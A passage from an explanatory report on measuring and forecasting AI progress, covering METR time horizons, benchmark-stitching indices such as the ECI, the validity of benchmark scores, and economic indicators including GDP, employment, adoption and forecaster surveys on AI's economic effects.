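The table shows how the 50% horizon has grown. The figures up to Claude Opus 4.6 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026), and the one for Claude Mythos Preview comes from Marcus. The last figure comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news outlet The Information on METR's November 20 update.

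| System | Length of task, in human working time |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (May 2026) | about 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (November 2026 update) | about a work week |

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced a larger set of tasks in January, found that the horizon doubled every 196.5 days over the whole period and every 130.8 days from 2023 on. Faisal puts the latest doubling time at 3.6 months. The small difference between the last two rates compounds quickly. A horizon of one work week would grow to about seven weeks in a year at the 130.8-day rate and ten at the 3.6-month rate. After two years, it would be about 48 weeks at the slower rate and 100 at the faster one.

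Trend lines like these can give very different dates from experts' judgment. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey, the median expert gave AI an even chance of completing eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave it an even chance by 2028. If task lengths kept doubling every 130.8 days from the Mythos preview's result in May, another system would pass eight hours about six months later, in late 2026.

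Time horizons can saturate too. METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Fitting the curve requires tasks that the system fails as well as tasks that it completes, and by early 2026 systems failed few of METR's tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher counts 19 software tasks that METR expected to take people more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. The model's estimated time horizon of 12 hours had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy," as Lee reports. In the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add much longer tasks but still describe capabilities as "getting harder to measure."

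The human timings are another source of error. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much errors in the timings matter. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. He could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also affect the doubling time.

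A forecaster can therefore have more confidence in the growth rate than in the level. Uncertainty about the level matters for a question such as "Will the 80% horizon pass eight hours by June?", because at recent growth rates a factor of 2.3 corresponds to four or five months of growth.

Even a steady doubling time may not mean steady progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes, and close to METR's straight line elsewhere. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although each is a tenfold increase. Some of the growth while systems were passing through the flat range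 may have come from the choice of tasks rather than faster improvement, so growth rates from that period should be extrapolated with caution.

### Composite indices

A composite index puts many benchmarks on one scale. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. Ho and colleagues (2025) developed the method behind it, benchmark stitching, which assigns one capability number *C* to each AI model, and a difficulty *D* and slope *s* to each benchmark. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

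1/(1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*))).

This is again a logistic curve, with the model's capability in place of time. A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *s* that best reproduce all the known scores.

The method can compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests. Suppose that every slope is 1 and that an old model scores 27% on an easy benchmark. A middle model scores 73% on the easy benchmark and 27% on a hard one, and a new model scores 73% on the hard one. In log-odds, 27% is −1 and 73% is +1, so the middle model is 2 units more capable than the old one, and the new model is 2 units more capable than the middle one. The formula predicts that the new model would score 95% on the easy benchmark and the old one 5% on the hard benchmark. In practice the method uses hundreds of scores, and they never fit the formula this exactly.

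A forecaster can extend the index beyond the life of any single test because new benchmarks can replace saturated ones. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, calls benchmark stitching a sound framework for extrapolating from varied models and benchmarks.

The zero point and unit of such a scale are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Whoever builds the index therefore has to fix the scale, for instance by assigning scores to two reference models. A one-point gain in capability then raises a model's log-odds on each benchmark by that benchmark's slope. A 10-point gain would raise a model's score from 50% to 73% on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, but only from 50% to 62% on one with a slope of 0.05.

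ECI points can also be converted roughly into working time. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam gives a rule of thumb that the 80% time horizon doubled with about every five ECI points among the models METR had tested. By that rule, a gain of 15 points multiplies the horizon by eight. Forecasters use the rule to estimate horizons for models that METR has not measured, and any error in it compounds with each doubling.

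METR used an index of this kind when it examined Anthropic's research in autumn 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on the company's own version of the ECI. METR described this as about two years of historical progress in one year.

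The comparison assumes that a point represents the same amount of progress at the top of the scale as at the bottom. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI capability has this property, unlike temperature in degrees Celsius. Stretching the lower part of the scale and compressing the upper part would not change the ranking of any model, but it might make the acceleration disappear. The stretched scale would no longer fit the benchmark scores with the same simple curves, which is a good reason to prefer the original for predicting those scores. But the better fit does not show that equal steps on the original scale are equally useful to an employer or equally dangerous.

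The index also shares the strengths and weaknesses of its benchmarks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caution that Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate the real improvement. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* similarly found that, in public data, the three measures that showed acceleration were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Developers can use those checks to train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for each success, so progress in these fields may be faster than elsewhere.

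### Do the scores measure real ability?

A score's construct validity is the extent to which it measures the ability it is named for. A language model may beat people on a reading comprehension test without having learned to comprehend what it reads. Second Thoughts notes that models had beaten people on one such test by 2018, when they were still useless for most tasks.

METR lists several ways its tasks differ from ordinary work. A program scores the results, no other person or agent is involved, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. METR found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

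The November update also included tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes coverage in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, AI models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. In the other, the models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Both tasks resemble parts of a researcher's job that a time horizon for software tasks would not measure.

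OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides the most direct evidence. It estimates how often AI agents completed real research tasks inside the company without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

These results can be roughly compared with METR's. If every task had the middle length of its group on a logarithmic scale (2.8 or 5.7 hours), fitting METR's curve to the results would give a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes for March and 2.2 hours for October. A work week is 18 times as long as the October horizon, so AI agents did far worse on the real tasks than METR's headline figure would suggest.

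The success rate of OpenAI's agents varied widely with the kind of work. They succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. The average success rate across all research tasks could therefore rise just because researchers handed over more monitoring, or fall because they trusted the agents with harder problems.

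Naam makes the comparison at 80% success and finds a larger gap. He estimates that AI reaches that rate on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The horizons forecasters derive from the ECI are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He concludes that the benchmarks badly mislead people about what AI can do now and how fast it is improving.

Part of the gap comes from how familiar the workers are with the tasks. The people METR timed were new to each task, while OpenAI's estimates presumably concern researchers who know the company's systems. Naam says that an expert might be up to ten times as fast as METR's testers. If so, a task that takes those testers a 40-hour week would take an insider about four hours, and the remaining gap at 50% is less than a factor of two. A factor of ten may be too high, but any large difference in familiarity would explain much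 of the gap.

METR has never presented the time horizon as a measure of whole jobs. Its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) said at the outset that the horizon's relation to real-world impact was unclear, and that the AI systems of the time could not reliably do even the work of a remote executive assistant. METR and others instead defend the trend. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential growth from very different starting levels.

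Time horizons can understate as well as overstate what AI agents can do. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* points to agents that have written a web browser or a C compiler and ported a large game to a new platform, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. Their work was imperfect but better than a simple reading of their time horizons would have suggested. These jobs all had very clear specifications, so they are evidence about one kind of work, and OpenAI's data are evidence about another.

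If the gap between test tasks and real ones stayed constant, progress on real tasks would only be delayed. At recent growth rates, a horizon on real tasks 18 times shorter than today's headline figure would reach that figure in 15 to 18 months. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, and the rough calculation from OpenAI's data gives this some support. At 50% success, the horizon on real tasks doubled in about five months, somewhat slower than METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months. At 80% success, it seems to have grown only from about 13 minutes to 16 in seven months, although this estimate depends on extending the curve far below the shortest tasks in the data, which take two hours.

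Slow growth at 80% could be due to flawed tasks rather than limited AI capability. Researchers sometimes assign tasks that are ambiguous or impossible, whereas METR screens such tasks out. If 15% of assignments were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and it could never exceed 85%. Naam adjusted his OpenAI figure for this and says that his conclusions hardly change. But the right adjustment is uncertain, and it matters most at the high success rates that someone would want before leaving an AI system to work alone.

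## Measures of economic and social impact

Forecasters who doubt that test scores reflect real work can forecast AI's effects on the economy instead. The most ambitious such target is transformative AI, although it is usually defined more by what AI could do than by what it has done.

### Definitions of transformative AI

Holden Karnofsky of the funder Open Philanthropy gave two definitions of transformative AI. The shorter one, in Karnofsky (2016), *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, is AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. This is an impact target, and nobody can say that AI has met it until the transition is well under way.

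The longer definition should help people judge whether transformative AI has arrived. Any one of three developments is enough:

- AI systems can do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that people later credit with such a transition.
- AI systems can do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of its wages, unaided and at about the cost of human workers.
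- A technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes the main driver of such a transition.

The condition about jobs is purely a capability target, because a system could meet it before anyone had used it to replace a worker. The condition about surveillance and weapons is an impact target, and the condition about science combines the two. Karnofsky acknowledges that neither definition strictly implies the other.

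Ajeya Cotra, then his colleague, quantified the comparison. The world economy grew by roughly 0.1% a year before 1700 and 1% a year after 1850, a tenfold acceleration. It now grows by 2–3% a year, so a similar acceleration would raise growth to 20–30% a year. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* gives that range for her definition. At 20% growth, the economy would double in just under four years.

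Cotra's full definition of transformative software refers to the growth that would follow if people used the software everywhere it was profitable. If governments banned most uses and growth stayed at 3%, the software could still be transformative. A statistician couldn't check this from measured growth alone and would have to estimate how fast the economy would have grown without the ban. Assuming profitable use everywhere is useful to a researcher who studies trends in computing and has no special insight into future laws, but it turns the definition into a capability target expressed in economic units.

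*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) divides the term "transformative AI" into three levels. Narrowly transformative AI could change one domain in a practically irreversible way, as nuclear weapons changed war. Transformative AI could do the same to most important aspects of life, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI could also cause radical changes in measures of human progress and well-being, as the industrial revolution did. Only the last level is as demanding as Karnofsky's short definition.

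All three levels require only the potential for such change, because nobody can be sure in advance what a technology will cause. This is sensible for planning, but it makes the lowest level almost useless as a forecasting target. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think that wider use of existing surveillance technology could irreversibly change policing and privacy, and that whether this happens depends more on politics than on technology. If they are right, AI reached the lowest level years ago.

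### GDP and productivity

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services a country produces, and real GDP is GDP adjusted for price changes. Labor productivity is real output per hour worked. The US government publishes its first estimate of a quarter's GDP about a month after the quarter ends, revises it over the next two months, and then revises it again each year. A forecasting question about growth should therefore specify which release will be used to resolve it.

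Measured productivity also changes when statisticians revise employment figures. In early 2026, they cut their estimate of US job growth by about 403,000 jobs, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*. That is about a quarter of a percent of the roughly 160 million jobs on US payrolls. If estimated hours fell in proportion, the revision alone added about a quarter of a percentage point to productivity growth.

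Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist who also co-founded an AI consulting firm, took the revised figures as a sign that AI was beginning to raise productivity. He estimated that productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average for the previous decade. In his account, companies that adopt a major technology first have to reorganize and retrain their staff, which lowers measured productivity before it rises. If he is right, weak productivity growth in the early years is little evidence either way, since both he and a skeptic would expect it.

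Other figures for the same period are much weaker. An article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, *Rast produktivnosti zaradi UI ne bo dosegla ravni računalniške revolucije* ("AI productivity growth will not match the computer revolution"), reports that labor productivity grew at an annual rate of 1.8% in the last quarter of 2025. It also cites a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes the effect of working people and machines harder. By that measure, productivity rose only 0.2% from a year earlier. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, judge that AI's effect on productivity has been small so far and that the recent pickup mostly predates generative AI.

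GDP can also rise because companies are building AI infrastructure, whether or not anyone benefits from using it. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) puts capital spending by five large technology companies at 2.3% of US GDP in the first nine months of 2026, up from 1.33% in 2025. But GDP excludes imports, and much of the computer equipment that makes up about three-quarters of a data center's cost comes from Asia. If all the equipment were imported and all the spending were in the United States, an increase in spending of 1% of GDP would directly add only about a quarter of a percentage point to growth.

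Estimates of AI investment's share of US growth in 2025 vary widely with how economists treat these imports. The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* (2026) reports estimates of 92%, 39% and approximately zero. A forecast that AI would account for at least half of that year's growth would be right or wrong depending on which method the question adopted.

### Goods that become cheap or free

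GDP has a deeper problem with technologies that make things very cheap. Suppose an economy produces only legal documents and haircuts. In the first year, people buy 100 documents and 900 haircuts at $10 each. AI then cuts the price of a document to 10 cents, and some document writers become barbers. People now buy 1,000 documents and 990 haircuts, with haircuts still at $10 each. Total spending is $10,000 in both years.

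If the output of documents rises tenfold and the output of haircuts rises 10%, real GDP growth depends on the prices statisticians use to add the two together.

| Method | Growth in real GDP |
|---|---|
| Value both years' output at the old prices | 99% |
| Value both years' output at the new prices | 11% |
| Take the geometric mean of the two results | 49% |
| Do the same every year while the change happens gradually | about 20% |

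The last method, chain-weighting, is closest to the one the United States uses. *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (Trammell, 2025) explains that under this method, growth in each period is approximately the average growth of all goods, weighted by their shares of spending. In the example, documents fall from 10% of spending to 1%, so a 10% increase in documents adds only 0.1 percentage points to growth, instead of the one point it would have added before.

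John Wentworth's *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* concludes that real GDP mostly tracks the goods that technology has not revolutionized. A commenter replied that this weighting is appropriate, because people in 1960 used scarce transistors for important tasks such as planning Moon missions, while the average transistor today does something much more trivial. Both points are sound, because the weights reflect how much buyers value a little more of each good. This makes real GDP useful for measuring living standards but a poor guide to how far a technology has advanced.

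Free goods are even harder to measure. If a chatbot gives someone free advice for which a lawyer would have charged $300, the direct effect is to lower GDP by $300. The client may be better off and may spend the money on something else, but GDP does not include the value of the advice itself.

More advanced AI could widen the gap between GDP and prosperity. Trammell argues that once general-purpose robots can make more robots, prosperity could explode while GDP does not, or the reverse. In *Comments on GWP Growth*, a review of a paper on growth in world output, the economist Anton Korinek asks "growth in what?", since economists defined GDP from a human-centered perspective. It is unclear what GDP would mean if AI systems produced most goods for one another.

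The best defense of GDP is that no other measure of economic change has such a long record or covers so many countries on similar terms. Trammell thinks that GDP can diverge from prosperity when we compare different paths that technology might take, but that this particular problem does not affect comparisons between countries or over short periods. The GDP record is less reliable over the very long run. Asterisk's *GDP We Really Don't Know How Good We Have It* describes the early figures from the Maddison Project, a widely used source, as educated guesses, and quotes the economic historian Gregory Clark calling the figures from before 1820 fictions.

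Comparing AI with the industrial revolution means relying on uncertain history, which forecasters can avoid by asking whether economic growth will exceed 20% in 2040. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has argued that growth might accelerate only after the chance to prepare has passed, so someone who needs early warning may prefer another target.

### Employment and its causes

Job figures come out sooner than GDP. The US government surveys employers every month and usually publishes the results early the next month. It revises them over the following two months and then once a year against tax records. A separate survey of households provides the unemployment rate and labor force participation, the share of the adult population that is working or looking for work. People who lose their jobs to AI and stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed, but they do lower the participation rate.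 Participation also falls when the population ages or more young people stay in school.

Employment totals can hide large changes in small groups. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow 25,000 firms, which employed 4.6 million workers with known occupations in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The lab ranks more than 730 occupations by how many of their tasks AI could affect. By April 2026, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations had grown by 1.1% a year, compared with 2.0% in the least exposed fifth. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment had shrunk by 3.8% a year in the most exposed occupations and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed.

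Over nearly three and a half years, the difference for young workers adds up to about 18%. But they held only 7.4% of the jobs in the sample, and the most exposed occupations accounted for 38.3%. If young people worked in the same mix of occupations as everyone else, young workers in the most exposed occupations would hold about 3% of all jobs. Slowing growth in those jobs by 5.8 points a year would lower total job growth by less than 0.2 points a year, which would be very hard to notice in national figures.

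It is harder to determine how much of the difference AI caused, because that depends on what would have happened without AI. For example, technology companies hired heavily before ChatGPT and then cut costs. If that alone would have reduced young people's employment in the most exposed occupations by 2% a year, AI would have caused only 1.8 of the 5.8 points.

The studies that Stanford Digital Economy Lab reviews try to isolate AI's effect in several ways, with conflicting results:

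- Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger compared American firms that adopted AI with firms that did not. Junior employment fell sharply at the adopters, while senior employment hardly changed.
- Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found the same age pattern in Denmark, but changes at a firm were unrelated to whether it encouraged the use of AI.
- Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that junior hiring had declined in exposed jobs, but that exposure to remote work could explain it.
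- A study by Tucker found less early-career hiring in exposed industries after ChatGPT, although some of the decline may have begun earlier.

The American and Danish findings may be compatible. Danish employees may use AI without encouragement, which would make the comparison between firms less informative, and American adopters may differ from other firms in ways that also reduce junior hiring. The remote-work explanation is harder to reconcile with earlier work by Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, whose results held when they controlled for remote work and interest rates and when they excluded the technology industry.

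Stanford Digital Economy Lab also found that young people's employment fell, or grew more slowly, in occupations where users tend to hand whole tasks to AI. It found no clear relationship in occupations where users tend to work alongside AI. We would expect this pattern if AI were replacing junior staff, but occupations that suit full delegation may have other things in common that explain it. The sample also excludes firms that opened or closed during the five years, so it misses new companies that hire young people to work with AI.

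The evidence that young workers have fallen behind in occupations exposed to AI is considerably stronger than the evidence that AI is the main reason. Studies of total employment mostly find little or no effect, which is compatible with a real effect on a small group. A forecasting question should therefore be about the size of the gap in a named dataset. How much of the gap AI caused should be a separate question with its own judges.

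### Labor's share of income

The labor share is the part of national income that workers receive as pay and benefits, and the rest is the capital share. Economists calculate both from the national accounts, so both figures come out about as late as GDP and change when GDP is revised. Economists must also decide how much of a self-employed person's income is pay and how much is a return on equipment.

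If machines replaced nearly all human labor, the labor share would approach zero, but it might not fall steadily. Automation raises the capital share by moving tasks from workers to machines, but machines also become cheaper. In the earlier example, people bought ten times as many documents but spent 90% less on them, so the owners of the machines that write them may earn little. The US capital share was rising long before generative AI, so a further increase is weak evidence about AI unless it departs from the old trend.

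### Adoption

Forecasters often use adoption, a deployment target, as an early sign of impact. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares surveys of firms with surveys of individuals. About 18% of US firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, according to the Census Bureau, while about 41% of individuals reported using generative AI for work that November. Both figures can be right, because the firms that have adopted AI may employ much more than 18% of workers, and because people also use AI at firms that have never officially adopted it.

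The surveys differ even on whether AI use at work is rising or falling. The Economist's *Investors bet on AI boom* reports that in one by Jonathan Hartley and colleagues, the share of Americans using generative AI at work fell from 46% in June 2025 to 37% in September. In another, by Alexander Bick and colleagues, daily use at work barely changed, from 12.1% of working-age adults in August 2024 to 12.6% a year later. In 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* still showed a decline in Hartley's survey but growth toward 50% in the surveys by Bick and Gallup.

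Survey organizers rarely revise old adoption figures, but they do change their questions. The Census Bureau changed its method in late 2025, after its adoption rate had grown by 68% in a year, so a forecast that extended the earlier trend would have been hard to grade. Adoption figures are also a poor measure of how much AI helps. Carollo and colleagues find that adoption is growing rapidly, but most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

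### The Technological Richter Scale

Some forecasters ask directly how important AI will be. The statistician Nate Silver devised the Technological Richter Scale to rank technologies by their overall effect on society. It places credit cards at Level 7 (technology of the decade), electricity at Level 8 (technology of the century), agriculture at Level 9 (technology of the millennium), and the rise of humans at Level 10.

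In summer 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel what level AI would reach by 2040. It repeated the question in spring 2026, when experts gave, on average, a 35% chance to Level 8, 24% to Level 9 and 11% to Level 10. Superforecasters gave almost the same answers.

Among people who answered both times, the experts' mean level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's mean rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. The share of experts who considered Level 8 most likely grew from 38% to 53%. But of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, only 15% raised their forecasts by more than one level, and 11% lowered them by more than one level.

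An average level is also hard to interpret. If each level means ten times as much impact as the one below it, as the name suggests, a person who gives even odds to Levels 7 and 9 has the same mean level as a person certain of Level 8 but expects about five times the impact.

The scale has an advantage over GDP because it can include effects on politics, war or personal life. It also refers to AI's actual impact, unlike Cotra's definition. But no instrument measures it, and judges in 2040 may not yet know whether AI will matter for a century or a millennium.

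The experts' average answers add up to a 35% chance that AI will be at least as important as agriculture by 2040. In the same survey, the median expert's answers about AGI imply about a 20% chance that it will arrive by 2039 (25% of 80%). The two figures are not necessarily inconsistent, because a few very high probabilities can raise an average above the median. Some panelists may well also expect enormous effects from AI that falls short of LEAP's definition of AGI, as Karnofsky's definitions allow.

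### Stanford's Takeoff Tracker

In 2021, the economist William Nordhaus asked whether the world was approaching an "economic singularity," in which improvements in computing and AI make growth accelerate rapidly. He concluded that it was not near. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) lists his six tests:

- Capital can readily replace labor.
- Productivity growth is rising.
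- The capital share of income is rising.
- Capital is growing relative to output.
- Information technology is a rising share of capital.
- More productivity growth is missing from the official accounts.

The lab launched its Takeoff Tracker in June 2026 and soon renamed it the Transformation Tracker. The tracker uses Nordhaus's tests for productivity, the capital share and information technology, along with indicators of its own. The lab found two of the other tests too difficult to measure regularly. It also left out the ratio of capital to output because an automated economy might eventually produce more from each unit of capital.

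| Evidence on July 1, 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Neutral | Growth in output, labor productivity, total factor productivity and energy consumption; capital's share of supply-chain income in electronics; the highest such share in any industry |
| Mild | Real interest rates; growth in electricity generation; computing equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and R&D |
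| Strong | The capital share of income; software and R&D as a share of private business assets |

Total factor productivity is output growth that more labor or capital can't explain. The supply-chain indicators estimate the share of each dollar spent on a product that eventually goes to owners of capital, including those at its suppliers. This share would reach 100% if machines could make the product, and all the machines needed to produce it, without human labor.

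All three measures of growth in output and productivity were neutral. Most of the other readings concern what companies own or how they divide their income, which can change before AI makes the economy more productive. Real interest rates, which moved from neutral to mild after the tracker's launch, can respond even earlier, because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and borrowers must offer them higher rates. However, investors' expectations may be wrong, and government borrowing also affects interest rates.

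To interpret each indicator, the lab fits a trend to data from about 1997 to 2019 and simulates how the indicator would have varied if the trend had stopped in 2010. A recent one-year average that reaches the 80th percentile of the simulations counts as mild evidence of a transformation, and one that reaches the 95th counts as strong evidence. An average at or below the 20th percentile would count as evidence against a transformation.

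Old trends can easily register as new evidence under this method. The lab chose it partly because it considers a persistent trend informative, but in its notes it describes both indicators with strong readings as continuing their historical rise. Those two indicators are therefore weak evidence that AI has recently changed the economy.

Chance could also explain some of the mild or strong readings. If the trends had stopped in 2010, each indicator would have a 20% chance of such a reading, so two or three of the 12 should have one. Six did, and if the indicators were independent, a count at least that high would occur about 2% of the time. Without the two old trends, the count is four out of ten, and the probability rises to about 12%. Several of the indicators depend on the same spending on computers and software, so the true probabilities are probably higher.

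## How far a capability forecast settles an impact forecast

On Stanford's tracker, output and productivity growth were still neutral in July 2026, although the best AI systems could by then complete about half of the software test tasks that take a person two working days. Someone who had known in 2020 exactly what AI would be able to do six years later could easily have predicted an economic boom that had not yet come. The boom may be late or may never come, and we can't tell which from a capability forecast alone.

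Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists 14 studies whose estimates of how much AI adds to annual economic growth range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. Much of the argument is about timing. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, describes an "alarmed" camp that expects AI to replace a large portion of white-collar labor within about a decade, and a "patient" camp that expects gradual change over several decades or longer.

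### Why the effects might be slow

Electricity is the usual precedent for a long lag between a capability and its impact. American cities got their first commercial power stations in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in the country's factories. Their share didn't reach about half until around 1920, and factory productivity surged in the 1920s.

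The economic historian Paul David explained the delay by the way factories were built. A steam engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts, and at first many owners replaced the engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and put up lighter, single-story buildings. Owners whose old plants still ran well had little reason to make these changes.

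Economists build similar lags into their forecasts of AI. Cunningham reports that Goldman Sachs puts the start of productivity booms at about 20 years after a breakthrough, when around half of businesses have adopted the technology, and that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put the lag for electricity at about 30 years.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's largest economic effects will take decades. They count technologies as important as electricity and the internet as "normal". They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. Methods can improve very quickly, but adoption proceeds only as fast as people learn new habits, organizations rearrange their work and regulators gain confidence. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous.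 One of their examples is a widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis, which did well in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it in practice.

AI's effects could also stay small after everyone has adopted it. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement between the two groups to "weak links," the steps in production that AI can't speed up. If half the working time on a project goes to tasks that AI can do instantly and half to tasks that it can't do at all, output per worker can at most double, however good AI becomes at the first half. The economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti, whose paper the article discusses, estimate that AI will raise output by only 4% by 2040. Weak links like the one in this example are also limits on AI's capability, because they disappear if AI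 learns to do the remaining tasks.

### Why they might be fast

The spread of electricity is a poor guide to how quickly people can get AI. Factory owners had to wait for power lines and pay for motors, but anyone with a phone can try a new model on the day a company releases it. According to Cunningham, the Penn Wharton Budget Model assumes that 40–50% of workers will use AI by the end of its first decade, in line with earlier technologies. In the survey data above, about 41% of individuals already used generative AI for work in November 2025, three years after the release of ChatGPT.

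Workers may not use AI for much. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated that generative AI assisted between 1.3% and 5.4% of US work hours in late 2024. AI has reached workers far faster than electric motors reached factories, but it is much less clear that employers are reorganizing work around it any faster.

Sufficiently capable AI might speed up the reorganization itself, because AI agents could do part of the work of connecting a new system to a company's records, rewriting its procedures and training its staff. *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), a post by the superforecaster Bayesian Investor, argues that if AI can create companies in which most of the employees are AIs, those companies can take business from established ones without waiting for them to change, and will have little trouble hiring.

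Some delays would remain. A drug company run by AI would still have to wait for clinical trial results, and new data centers and power plants take years to build. But if capable AI removes even some of the obstacles, the lag between capability and impact depends on how capable AI becomes. History is then a better guide to the lag when people must fit AI into their work than when AI can do that itself.

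### What forecasters expect if they know the capabilities

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked forecasters for both kinds of belief. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Respondents predicted the US economy in 2030 and 2050, first overall and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. The survey took respondents eight hours on average.

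The scenarios cover research, creative work, business tasks, programming and robotics. The table lists the conditions for programming and robotics, along with the average probability that economists gave each scenario.

| Scenario | Programming | Robotics | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI can do about half of freelance jobs that take an experienced person a day | Robots can unload dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% |
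| Moderate | AI can do almost all freelance jobs that take up to five days | Robots do the dishes as fast as people, and robotaxis can go anywhere a human driver can | 47.4% |
| Rapid | No human freelancer can outperform AI | Robots can work in any home or factory in the world | 14.0% |

A system counts as having an ability if it is as cheap and reliable as human professionals, even if nobody uses it. The scenarios are therefore capability targets, although their cost and reliability conditions remove two common obstacles to adoption. Respondents predicted which scenario a panel of experts would most often choose at the end of 2030, so the probabilities also depend on how they expected the panel to vote.

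Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario a 12.6% chance, and the public gave it 18.1%. The next table shows each group's median forecasts, overall and if progress is rapid.

| Group | Annual growth, 2025–2029 | Annual growth, 2045–2049 | Labor force participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5%; 3.3% if rapid | 2.5%; 3.5% if rapid | 58.3%; 55.0% if rapid |
| AI experts | 2.5%; 3.7% if rapid | 3.0%; 5.3% if rapid | 60.0%; 54.0% if rapid |
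| Superforecasters | 2.5%; 3.7% if rapid | 2.5%; 4.0% if rapid | 58.2%; 54.6% if rapid |
| Public | 2.4%; 3.5% if rapid | 2.8%; 4.5% if rapid | 60.0%; 57.7% if rapid |

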